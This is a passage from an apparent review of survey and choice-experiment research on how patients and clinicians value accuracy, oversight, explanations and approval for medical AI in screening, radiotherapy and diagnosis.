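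These averages combine groups with very different preferences. About 40 per cent of respondents put accuracy first, and their estimated loss from using AI alone was only 0.097, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For another 42 per cent, the loss was 2.957, about six times what the largest improvement in accuracy was worth to them. The remaining 18 per cent also disliked every reduction in the specialists' role, but the estimates for this group are erratic and, taken literally, imply that they wanted a less accurate AI. The first group might give up the specialists if the AI were certified as highly accurate, but the second group seems unlikely to.

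After each choice, respondents said whether they would take part in screening if Australia introduced the programme they had picked. Fifty-seven per cent always said yes, and 12 per cent never did. Among people who had been screened before, Pearce and colleagues predict that uptake would be 5.3 per cent lower if AI replaced one specialist than if it supported both. Some respondents may not have realised that they would be losing a second radiologist, since only 21 per cent already knew that two read each mammogram.

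What people are told can change their answers. In *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,063 people in Australia and studied the effect of telling women more about AI. According to *AI and breast screening*, a summary by the researchers' own university, Monash, women who learned more about AI's benefits were more supportive and less likely to avoid screening. They cared most about accuracy, but also wanted clear accountability for errors and did not want the developers alone to be responsible. Approving a system is unlikely to meet this demand for accountability.

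Resistance to AI reading mammograms alone varies by country. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes strong support for AI-only reading in a Swedish study and lower support in studies from Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. Age may matter too. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey at a breast unit, patients aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 40 to prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

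The findings for radiotherapy are different. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, Lewandowska, Street and colleagues asked 533 Australians to choose between treatment centres. At some centres the AI made suggestions and doctors approved the treatment, while at others the AI planned and delivered the treatment by itself. On average, people preferred the doctors' approval, but the detailed results in Lewandowska's doctoral thesis, *Valuing Digital Health* (2026), show that the strength of this preference varied widely. Full autonomy lowered utility by 3 in a group of about 7 per cent and by 0.11 to 0.17 in the three other groups. Weighted by size, the small group accounts for nearly two thirds of the average loss.

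Surprisingly, people minded an autonomous AI less for radiotherapy than for reading mammograms, perhaps partly because the radiotherapy descriptions also mentioned missed cancers, treatment delays and costs of up to 100 Australian dollars a visit, which gave people a lot else to worry about. The two studies also measured utility on different scales, so only the patterns within each study are safe to compare.

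Zhang and colleagues report that people in the radiotherapy study would pay US$79 for oversight and US$2 to be asked for consent before the AI learns from their data. These prices are hard to believe, because Lewandowska's average estimates for the two features are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.40. She used a different model to calculate prices, but that can hardly explain a fortyfold difference. The thesis table also seems to list some estimates next to the wrong levels, since as printed it implies that people would rather pay $35 than nothing. Until someone resolves this, the study is better evidence of who wants oversight than of what they would pay for it.

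### Approval can come first for trust and second for use

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch and phone app that detects possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of product labels. For each pair, patients said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a device.

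| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A health professional verifies the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit compared with usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Governance, meaning approval of the device, ranked first only for trust in this study, although Zhang and colleagues list it as the most important attribute. When patients chose which device to use, verification by a professional came first and approval came fourth. The confidence intervals for approval and verification overlap on both questions, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The reversal still makes sense, because a patient may believe that an approved watch works but not want to act on its alert until a professional has looked at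 it. A researcher who asked only about trust might wrongly conclude that approval can replace verification by a clinician.

Approval also influenced some patients' choices much more than others'. It made patients with high reading health literacy, who can easily follow written medical information, 19.9 points more likely to choose a device, compared with only 5.8 points for those with low literacy. Verification by a professional added 30.1 points among patients aged 55 and over, and about 13 or 14 points among younger ones. A hospital that relied on approval instead of verification by a professional would probably reassure patients who easily follow written medical information but lose some of its older patients. The overall figure for approval may be too high for the general population, since 78 per cent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and all had volunteered for a register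 of people interested in health research.

The labels either mentioned approval or left it out, whereas Bracic and colleagues told respondents when an AI had no FDA approval. Patients whose label didn't mention approval may have assumed that the device had it. The studies therefore measure slightly different things, and neither shows whether approval makes verification less valuable. Zhu and colleagues report no interaction between approval and verification. Pearce and colleagues and Lewandowska designed their choice tasks to estimate the separate effect of each feature, so their results don't test whether one feature can replace another either.

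### Second opinions, consent, notification and appeal

Unlike routine review, a second opinion takes a doctor's time only when a patient asks for one. In a separate part of their study, Zhu and colleagues had each patient rate four labels, one at a time. Patients agreed that they would seek a second opinion in 63 per cent of these ratings and that they would trust the device's results in 71 per cent. These figures total 134 per cent, so patients must have agreed with both statements in at least a third of the ratings. Patients can therefore want a second opinion even when they trust the AI. However, every label also told patients to talk to their doctor after an alert, and some may have thought of that as the second opinion.

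If 63 per cent of patients asked for a second opinion, offering review on request would save a hospital only about a third of the doctors' time. The share who would actually ask could well be much lower, since the 63 per cent comes only from ratings. A choice experiment could include "a doctor reviews the diagnosis if you ask" as a level between routine review and none. If people valued this almost as much as routine review, a hospital could offer it and keep most of its patients while using fewer doctors' hours, though the saving would depend on how many patients asked.

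Consent can mean permission to use a patient's data to improve an AI, or permission to use the AI in the patient's care. A patient who lets her scans train an AI has not agreed to let it plan her treatment, so researchers who ask about "consent to AI" should specify which they mean. In the radiotherapy study, people preferred an AI that needed their permission before it used their medical data to improve itself. This preference varied less across the four groups than the preference for doctors' oversight, with estimates between 0.22 and 0.49, although the lowest and highest were not clearly different from zero. Lewandowska also asked radiotherapy professionals whether informed consent should cover the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment recommendations. She describes support as strong, although she reports it at 43 per cent.

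Notification is difficult to study with choice experiments because the description of each option already tells respondents that AI is involved. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume patients know AI is involved, and they note that clinics rarely tell patients about an AI's governance, training data or performance. Patients can see a clinician in the room, but FDA approval can reassure only those who hear about it. To study notification, researchers could describe a diagnosis to all respondents, telling half at the start that an AI made it and the other half only afterwards. If those told afterwards trusted the clinic less, the difference would estimate how much trust is lost through late disclosure.

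How much people value a right to appeal may also depend on when they are asked. Someone choosing between two clinics does not yet know the diagnosis and may see little use for an appeal. She may feel differently once the AI has told her that her rash needs no treatment and the rash keeps getting worse. Researchers could randomly assign respondents a welcome or an unwelcome result, then ask whether they would give up an earlier appointment for the right to have a doctor reconsider the result. They should also tell respondents who hears the appeal and how long it takes, because an appeal that takes three months would be of little use to someone with a worsening rash.

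## Varying the medical situation in experiments with patients

A patient may accept an AI's diagnosis of a rash but refuse its diagnosis of a lump in her breast. She may also refuse an AI at an unfamiliar clinic but accept the same system when her own doctor recommends it. Researchers use vignette experiments to find out which features of a situation change people's answers. Participants read descriptions in which these features vary at random, then respond to them. Each participant usually reads only one version of a feature, which makes guessing what the researchers are testing harder than in a choice experiment.

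### How a vignette isolates one condition

Suppose 1,000 people imagine that a clinic has photographed their rash. Half of them read that a dermatologist diagnosed psoriasis, and the other half read that an AI system did. Because people are assigned to the two versions at random, the two halves will be similar in age, health and opinions about technology. If 70 per cent of the first half and 55 per cent of the second would start the treatment, the difference of 15 percentage points, give or take about 6 points for chance, is due to the one sentence that changed. But if the second half also read that the result would arrive within the hour, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the AI and how much to the speed.

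Researchers can still vary several features in one study if each varies independently of the others, as in a choice experiment. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) varied eight features this way, with two versions of each.

A change of wording can only have an effect if people notice it, so researchers often include a manipulation check, in which respondents say afterwards what they read. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany about eye doctors who use AI. In the first, 95 of 625 respondents (15 per cent) failed the check, and in the second, 189 of 850 (22 per cent) failed one of two checks. The main analyses excluded these people. This can undo the balance that random assignment creates between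 the groups, because people who misremember an AI version may differ from those who misremember a version without AI. When the researchers repeated the analyses with these people included, most results held, but one effect in the first experiment was no longer statistically significant. It is safer to base the main analysis on all respondents and to use the check in a pilot study to find wording that people miss.

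Participants also infer things that a vignette doesn't state. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults read about a physician. The description either said that the physician used AI for administration, diagnosis or therapy, or didn't mention AI. Even mentioning AI for administration lowered the physician's average rating for competence from 3.85 to 3.71 and for empathy from 4.00 to 3.80. Administrative AI doesn't diagnose or treat patients, so participants had probably inferred something about the kind of doctor who uses AI.

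Whether this inference is a problem depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital that wants to know how patients will react when doctors disclose their use of AI should allow it, because real patients will make it too. A researcher who wants to know whether patients object to the AI itself has to prevent it, for example by giving the doctor the same record of correct diagnoses in both versions. She should also ask respondents afterwards how competent they thought the doctor was.

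### AI or a human with the same accuracy

The best-known experiments on replacing a human with AI are in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In one, 40 per cent of people signed up for a stress diagnosis when a human would provide it and 26 per cent when a computer would, according to *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*. In another, people would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than to switch from the human to the AI.

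A choice experiment in the same series varied the provider, the price and the accuracy, which was 81, 84 or 87 per cent. The average utility of an automated provider was −29.78, with a standard deviation of 52.23, so participants resisted it on average. But if individual values were roughly bell-shaped, more than a quarter of participants preferred the automated provider when price and accuracy were equal. By the same calculation, nearly everyone preferred higher accuracy, so participants disagreed more about AI than about accuracy.

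People who resist an AI that is only as accurate as a human may still prefer a more accurate one. In three further experiments, participants rated their preference between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI was more accurate than the human, participants on average preferred the AI, with means between 4.64 and 5.97. Longoni and colleagues had written that participants resisted AI even when it performed better, because participants favoured a better AI less strongly than people choosing between two humans favoured the better human. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) say they never meant that people always reject AI, only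 that being automated counts against a provider and that better performance or a lower price can make up for it. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification, but *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* still reports that most participants preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis, the opposite of what the averages show.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to patients' worry that an AI will overlook what is particular to them, which they call uniqueness neglect. They report that in their experiments, people who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more. They also report that the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision.

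Later experiments with other designs support this account only in part. Consistent with it, Schaffernak and colleagues found that people expected a doctor to pay less attention to their own circumstances when the doctor's AI suggested a diagnosis. (This effect was no longer significant in the first experiment when everyone was included, but it appeared again in the second.) Robertson and colleagues told half of their respondents that the AI would use 36 measurements to produce a plan "just for you", but this had no clear effect on how many chose the AI. Promising that a trained counsellor would interview the patient for 45 minutes did have an effect. Perhaps people doubt that more data will make an AI's advice more suited to them as individuals, or perhaps they like the idea of someone listening to them.

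*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) gives a second explanation, which is more directly relevant to black boxes. It attributes the resistance partly to people's feeling that algorithms are hard to understand, and partly to their mistaken belief that they understand how doctors decide. Experiments that compare an AI with a human can't separate this explanation from uniqueness neglect, because the two providers differ in both respects. To measure the effect of opacity alone, a researcher would use the same AI in both versions and change only whether the doctor can follow its reasoning.

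### A doctor who uses AI

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found that people were considerably less willing to seek help from a doctor who used AI as an aid, which suggests that they don't object only to AI that replaces a human. In June 2024, they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to Doctor M, who has "average experience and expertise". Each person read one of four descriptions, assigned at random. The table gives the average intention to seek the doctor's help, rated on a five-point scale that Chen and Cui converted to run from 0 to 1.

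| What respondents read about Doctor M | Respondents | Intention to seek help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 421 | 0.50 |
| Does not use AI, such as ChatGPT, at all | 435 | 0.63 |
| Uses AI, such as ChatGPT, to a moderate extent | 481 | 0.34 |
| Uses AI, such as ChatGPT, extensively | 425 | 0.30 |

The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Moderate use of AI lowers the average by 0.16 compared with a doctor who doesn't mention AI, but by 0.29 compared with one who explicitly uses none. Nearly half of the larger difference therefore comes from respondents rating the doctor who explicitly avoids AI above the one who doesn't mention it. Chen and Cui's headline estimate pools the two groups without AI and the two with it, so it falls between these figures. The first baseline is better for a hospital whose doctors currently don't mention AI, while the second is better for predicting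 what happens if a rival clinic advertises that it uses none.

Every description of AI in Chen and Cui's study named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Respondents trusted the doctor much less, both as a professional and as a person, perhaps because they pictured her typing their symptoms into a program they use for everyday tasks. Chen and Cui acknowledge that people might respond differently to other kinds of medical AI. A simple follow-up would randomly assign respondents to descriptions that name either ChatGPT or software that a regulator has approved for the patient's condition.

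ChatGPT's name can't be the whole explanation, because labels have lowered ratings in other experiments too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, all participants read the same advice, labeled as coming from a physician, an AI, or both. Participants who saw either label that mentioned AI rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. The label seems to matter more than anything people notice in the text. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants without medical training could not effectively tell a language model's answers from a doctor's.

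These results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Longoni and colleagues that resistance disappears when AI only supports a human. But "support" is vague and may cover uses that patients regard quite differently.

### What the AI does and when the doctor looks at it

Schaffernak and colleagues varied the AI's role in visits to an eye doctor. Participants read descriptions of four visits, written with ophthalmologists: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from an image of the eye, and a glaucoma check-up. In the first experiment, with 489 people, the doctor used no AI, an AI that only highlighted features in the images, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

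The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor consulted the AI. She either looked at its output together with the images or gave her own assessment before consulting it. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| AI support | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Willingness to follow the advice, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.54 |
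| Highlights features, seen with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Suggests a diagnosis, seen with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Highlights features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggests a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | | 5.35 | 5.67 |

An AI that only highlighted features did not lower trust in the first experiment, and in the second it raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI. An AI that suggested a diagnosis lowered trust, mainly when the doctor saw the suggestion together with the images. In the second experiment, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggestion than with highlighting when the doctor saw the suggestion and images together, but only 0.19 points lower when she had already made her own assessment. Judging by participants' comments, this may be because they worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the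 doctor before she had thought the case through.

The effect of timing may arise partly because the doctor who went first also told the patient her own assessment before consulting the AI. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". To separate the effect of timing from that of openness, researchers could add a version in which the doctor doesn't share her assessment, but a notice explains that all doctors at the clinic record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

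Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between the versions. All four visits ended with a worrying finding that needed treatment, and people may follow such advice as a precaution even when they have doubts about how the doctor reached it. Schaffernak and colleagues expect larger effects when the advice is to do nothing. Their participants were about 25 years old on average, mostly women, and mainly employees studying part-time, so the results may not apply to glaucoma patients, who are usually older.

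*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) surveyed 524 American adults in November 2025 and asked which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. The answers give some evidence that people prefer the doctor to diagnose before the AI does. A doctor who diagnoses first and then checks with AI was chosen by 26.7 per cent, while 7.8 per cent chose an AI that diagnoses first and a doctor who reviews it. But 62.8 per cent chose a doctor relying only on her own expertise, so most of these respondents did not share the Germans' view that some AI is better than none. The respondents came from a commercial panel and nearly two thirds were men, so the percentages are poor estimates for the whole population.

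### A doctor's recommendation and proof of accuracy

Robertson and colleagues asked how to get patients to choose an AI. In January and February 2021, they surveyed 2,675 American adults, including large numbers of Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Each person imagined that their primary care physician suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and offered a diagnosis from either a specialist, Dr Williams, or a clinic, Med-X, where a nurse takes samples and an AI alone analyses them. After weighting to match the population, 47.1 per cent chose the AI. Half of the respondents had read that the AI was more accurate than specialists, so this figure does not estimate how many would choose an AI that was only as accurate as a specialist.

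The next table gives the odds ratio for each change in the description. The last column converts it into a percentage, assuming that 40 per cent of people would choose the AI without the change.

| Change in the description | Odds ratio | Would choose the AI (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor says studies prove the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 50% |
| A trained counsellor listens to the patient | 1.27 | 46% |
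| The doctor recommends the AI to all her patients and has appointments ready | 1.25 | 45% |
| The AI tailors its advice to the patient | 1.11 | 43% |
| Designers have tested the AI for racial bias | 1.10 | 42% |
| Designers have tested the AI for financial bias | 1.10 | 42% |
| The doctor will explain the results and include them in her own opinion | 0.88 | 37% |

Only the first three effects are statistically significant. The largest is that of accuracy, but the wording combines evidence with endorsement, because the patient's own doctor vouches for the studies. A sceptical patient might ignore the same claim in the clinic's brochure. Researchers could separate the two influences by testing four versions, in which either the doctor or the brochure describes the AI, with or without the studies. The recommendation has a similar problem. It comes with an appointment that the nurse has already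 arranged, so some people may have followed the doctor's advice while others took the easier option.

Robertson and colleagues were most surprised that the doctor's promise to explain the results and form her own opinion did not make people more willing to choose the AI. They had expected people to accept AI more readily as an input to their doctor's decision. But the doctor made the same promise about the results "from either clinic", so it gave people a reason to prefer the AI only if they valued her help more with an AI's results than with a specialist's. This result therefore doesn't contradict the strong preference for a clinician in the choice experiments. A better test would promise the doctor's review for the AI's results only.

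### How serious the illness is

People chose the AI about as often for possible leukaemia, which can be fatal, as for sleep apnoea (odds ratio 0.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.82 to 1.17, calculated from the published standard error). If 40 per cent would choose the AI for one illness, between about 35 and 44 per cent should choose it for the other. A large difference between these two diseases is therefore unlikely. But they differ in more than severity, and a fear of relying on a machine for leukaemia could have offset a wish for the most accurate test.

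The experiments on eye doctors gave similar results. People viewed the glaucoma visit less favourably than the screening or the emergency, but the effects of the AI's role and timing did not differ clearly between the four visits. Again, the visits differed in several ways at once. A cleaner test would keep the disease, the doctor and the procedure the same and change only the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. For example, it could use a rash that might be eczema or an early skin cancer.

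Severity can still matter. High stakes changed how the general public rated explanations, and in the survey by Busch and colleagues, patients in very poor health were much less willing to trust AI with a vital decision. Healthy people who imagine having leukaemia may not respond as they would if they were ill.

### Which patients are more willing

Researchers can randomly assign a description but not a patient's past, so most evidence about personal characteristics is correlational. In Chen and Cui's study, frequent users of AI lost less trust in Doctor M when she used AI. They may have learned from experience what AI does well, or people who like AI may both use it more and object less when a doctor uses it. Chen and Cui also asked participants about their use and knowledge of AI only after they had read about the doctor, so the description could have influenced their answers. To measure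 the effect of experience, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a medical AI to use for two weeks before the experiment.

How knowledge of AI relates to people's attitudes is less clear. Chen and Cui report that the loss of trust was larger among people who said they knew more about AI, but the estimate is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). By contrast, Busch and colleagues found that patients who described themselves as experts viewed AI more favourably than other patients did. Neither study tested participants' knowledge.

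Distrust of medicine can make people either less or more willing to accept medical AI. Bracic and colleagues cite research in which people who mistrusted medicine also mistrusted medical AI, and other research in which people preferred an AI's diagnosis if they thought clinicians would overlook what was unique about them. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, trust in one's own provider and trust in hospitals had no clear relation to whether people chose the AI. The odds of choosing it were 1.29 times as high for each extra point of trust in AI companies on an 11-point scale. Compared with white respondents, Black respondents had lower odds of choosing the AI (odds ratio 0.73) and Native Americans had higher odds (1.37). Robertson and colleagues suggest that structural racism may have left Black patients with lasting distrust, but they have no firm explanation for the Native American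 result.

Findings on politics differ with the question asked. Conservatives in that experiment were considerably less likely to choose the AI clinic. Chen and Cui had predicted that Republicans would mind a doctor's use of AI more than others would, but they found no difference between the parties. Conservatives may object to AI that works alone but react to a doctor's use of it much as everyone else does. The findings may also differ because the studies measured politics differently and took place more than three years apart, with the launch of ChatGPT in between.

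Whether the patient can get to a doctor at all is the least studied condition, and it may be the most important for policy. Bracic and colleagues note that the FDA has cleared a tool that lets a technician check for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, and that such tools could help people who have trouble getting to one. *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a survey in Polish villages and small towns, found that only 5.9 per cent of patients would fully trust an AI's diagnosis even with a doctor involved, and 40.7 per cent were unsure. The survey had no city dwellers for comparison, so it can't show whether distance from a doctor makes people more willing to accept AI. Robertson and colleagues found no clear difference between people with and without a regular provider, but their vignette offered everyone a specialist. Researchers could easily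 vary access at random by telling respondents that the next appointment with a dermatologist is tomorrow, in three months or not available.

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 patients in 15 countries. Nine of the studies compared AI alone, a physician alone and the two together, and in all nine most patients preferred the combination. Similarly, in a study of prostate biopsies, *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 122 of 130 patients were comfortable with AI assistance as long as a pathologist was responsible for the final report.

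In six of the nine studies, some patients were also willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. In one of these, on skin cancer screening, 94 per cent would accept AI as an aid and 41 per cent would accept it alone, according to Chen and Cui. As with the Swiss menu of human control, patients who prefer the combination may still accept AI by itself.

It is hard to say which patients view AI more favourably. Two studies in the review found that patients with more education were more willing to take part in AI research, while another found that older and less educated patients were more likely to trust an AI's assessment. Studies from Asia reported more favourable attitudes than those from Europe and North America, but they asked about different cancers and uses of AI. Fewer than 5 per cent of the patients had cancer that had spread, although these patients may have particular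 reasons to worry, such as the fear that a pessimistic prediction will lead to less treatment.

The table lists the conditions with the direction of each effect and the kind of evidence for it.

| Condition | Effect on acceptance or trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of an equally accurate human | Lower | Random assignment |
| AI more accurate than the human alternative | Higher, and most people then prefer the AI | Random assignment |
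| Doctor known to use AI | Lower in most experiments, but not when the AI only highlights features | Random assignment |
| AI suggests a diagnosis instead of only highlighting features | Lower trust, with less effect on willingness to follow the advice | Random assignment |
| Doctor states her own assessment before seeing the AI's diagnosis | Higher | Random assignment |
| Doctor says studies prove the AI more accurate | Higher | Random assignment |
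| Doctor recommends the AI and has appointments ready | Higher | Random assignment |
| Counsellor listens to the patient | Higher | Random assignment |
| More serious illness in the vignette | No clear effect | Random assignment |
| Patient's own poor health | Lower | Correlation |
| Frequent use of AI | Higher | Correlation |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Mixed | Correlation |
| Distrust of medicine | Mixed | Correlation |
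| More education | Mixed | Correlation |
| No access to a doctor | Unknown | No direct comparison |

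## Asking clinicians what they require before using opaque AI

A dermatologist who uses the rash reader, unlike her patient, may be sued if the diagnosis is wrong. She can also look at the rash herself, so she notices when the system disagrees with her. Safeguards also take up her working time. If reading an explanation takes two minutes and she sees 30 patients a day, she spends an hour a day on explanations. Patients who want a doctor to check every AI diagnosis don't spend their own time on the checks, so their answers are a poor guide to what clinicians will require.

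Clinicians also differ in how much they can check. A radiologist can read a mammogram without the AI, but the family doctor who ordered it usually has to rely on the report.

### Clinicians who order mammograms but don't read them

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues, 2020) reports a choice experiment with 91 American primary care providers, including physicians and nurse practitioners. In each of 15 tasks, respondents chose among two AI products and a radiologist working alone. A note stated that the average American radiologist misses about 15 per cent of cancers and gives 11 per cent of healthy women a false alarm.

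The full estimates are in Hendrix's dissertation, *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostics* (2020). The table gives the average part-worths.

| Attribute | Worst level | Middle level | Best level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 15%: −1.38 | 11%: 0.08 | 6%: 1.30 | 2.68 |
| False alarms | 15%: −0.93 | 11%: 0.19 | 6%: 0.75 | 1.68 |
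| Who can understand the AI's reasoning | Nobody: −0.77 | Only AI experts: −0.02 | Clinicians: 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Evidence | Observational data: −0.82 | Trial and observational data: 0.40 | Randomised trial: 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Images a radiologist reviews | None: −0.75 | The 30% most likely to show cancer: 0.34 | All: 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Patients well represented in the data | 50%: −0.57 | 75%: −0.03 | 100%: 0.59 | 1.16 |

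Because the levels for missed cancers are numbers, these estimates show approximately when providers would switch from an understandable system to a more accurate black box. Utility rises by 1.56 when clinicians, rather than nobody, can understand the system's reasoning. It rises by 1.22 when the system misses 6 per cent of cancers instead of 11, and by 1.46 when it misses 11 per cent instead of 15. If utility changes evenly between the levels, a provider with average preferences would be indifferent between a black box that misses 6 cancers in 100 and an understandable system that misses about 12. With 91 respondents, the estimate of 12 could easily be a point higher or lower.

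That is a lot of missed cancers to accept for the sake of understandable reasoning. The providers were also choosing for their patients, who would bear the harm of a missed cancer while the providers got the reasoning. A study could ask the same providers to choose a system for their own or their partner's mammogram and see whether the switching point falls.

Nearly half of the value providers place on understandable reasoning (0.75 of 1.56) comes from moving from "nobody" to "only AI experts" understanding it, even though the providers themselves would understand such a system no better. They may be reassured that somebody competent can find out what went wrong. If so, an independent technical audit might give them part of what they want from an explanation.

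The experiment also allows a rough test of the two views that Holm distinguishes, one based on validation and the other on explanation. A black box backed by a randomised trial scores −0.77 + 0.42 = −0.35. A system that clinicians can understand but that has only observational data behind it scores 0.79 − 0.82 = −0.03. With everything else equal, the average provider would choose the second with a probability of about 58 per cent. The gap and the sample are too small to settle whether validation or explanation matters more to providers. Adding observational data to a trial did not make a system more attractive to them, so a developer who already has a good trial has little reason to collect more data just to persuade these providers.

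On average, respondents valued a radiologist's review of the most suspicious 30 per cent of images almost as highly as a review of all of them, but Hendrix estimates that about a quarter belonged to a group for whom review of every image was the most important feature. A clinic that let the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself would satisfy most of these providers but lose the trust of some.

### Radiologists and the value of their time

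*Radiologist Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support During Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Hendrix et al., 2022) put similar questions to 66 American radiologists, out of 150 invited. They made eight choices about tools that detect cancer and eight about tools that predict a woman's future risk, and could always choose to work without AI.

Allegretto, in *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, reports that for detection, radiologists were most interested in a tool that finds 94 per cent of cancers while marking fewer than a quarter of examinations. The probability of choosing AI with this feature was 95 per cent. Radiologists also preferred to see the AI's marks only after finishing their own review. This order lets a radiologist check the AI against her own reading, a safeguard available only to somebody who can read the image. Between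 46 and 60 per cent intended to adopt any of the tools on offer. Another 26 to 33 per cent were enthusiastic about AI but lost interest when a tool's features did not suit them, so the design of the tool matters most for this group.

von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, surveyed 114 German radiologists between September 2020 and March 2021. Respondents chose between two tools or neither. The tools differed in their provider, their use, their quality, the time they saved and their price, which was €3, €6 or €9 for each scan. The estimates imply that radiologists would pay about €5.20 more per scan for a tool that makes the work 50 per cent faster instead of 10 per cent. They would pay about €3.00 more for one that detects abnormalities they would miss themselves.

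Von Wedel and Hagist first included tools of worse quality, but dropped them because the experts who tested the questionnaire avoided every such tool. The final experiment therefore compared speed only with improvements on the radiologist's own performance, so it doesn't show that radiologists care more about speed than about quality. How German radiologists are paid may also have influenced the results. Most respondents worked in outpatient practices, where payment depends on the number of scans, so saving time can raise income while better quality usually doesn't.

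The headline finding, that radiologists would adopt an average tool with a probability of 81 per cent, also needs correcting, because the calculation leaves out the price and so treats the tool as free. At €6 per scan, the same estimates give a probability of 62 per cent. When asked directly, only 35 per cent of the radiologists said they planned to invest in AI in future, and 46 per cent were unsure.

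The German study didn't specify whether any of the tools came with an explanation, so it can't show what radiologists require of a black box. It does show that they value speed highly, which counts against a safeguard that slows them down.

### How many minutes a safeguard is worth

Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, measured how much safeguards were worth to clinicians in minutes of planning time. They surveyed 82 Australian radiotherapy professionals about AI that helps to plan treatment, for example by outlining the healthy organs that the radiation should avoid. Compared with current planning, the systems in the survey added 30 minutes per patient, took the same time, or saved 30 or 60 minutes. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

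| Change in the AI system | Time saving of equal value, in minutes per patient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines as precise as manual ones, instead of less precise | 111 | 81 to 141 |
| Basic explanation instead of a black box | 59 | 39 to 79 |
| In-depth explanation instead of a black box | 56 | 35 to 77 |
| Outlines more precise than manual ones, instead of equally precise | 43 | 25 to 61 |
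| Works within existing software | 38 | 24 to 52 |
| A clinician verifies and signs off the output, instead of full autonomy | 32 | 18 to 46 |

The 111-minute figure refers to the precision of the outlines. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the value of keeping current diagnostic accuracy, but these systems did not diagnose anything. The figure is also far above 60 minutes, the largest saving the study offered, and it assumes that every minute saved is worth the same. In the study's main model, the first half-hour saved adds 1.16 to a system's utility and the second adds only 0.47, while less precise outlines subtract 3.58. A full hour therefore makes up for less than half of the loss. If each further half-hour were also worth 0.47, it would take about three hours to make up for all of it. We can safely conclude that no realistic time saving would persuade the average respondent to accept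 worse outlines.

The figure for explanations is more reliable because it lies within the range respondents saw. On average, they would accept a black box instead of an equally precise system with a basic explanation if the black box saved about an hour per patient. They valued an in-depth explanation, which also covered the algorithms and data sources, no more highly than a basic one.

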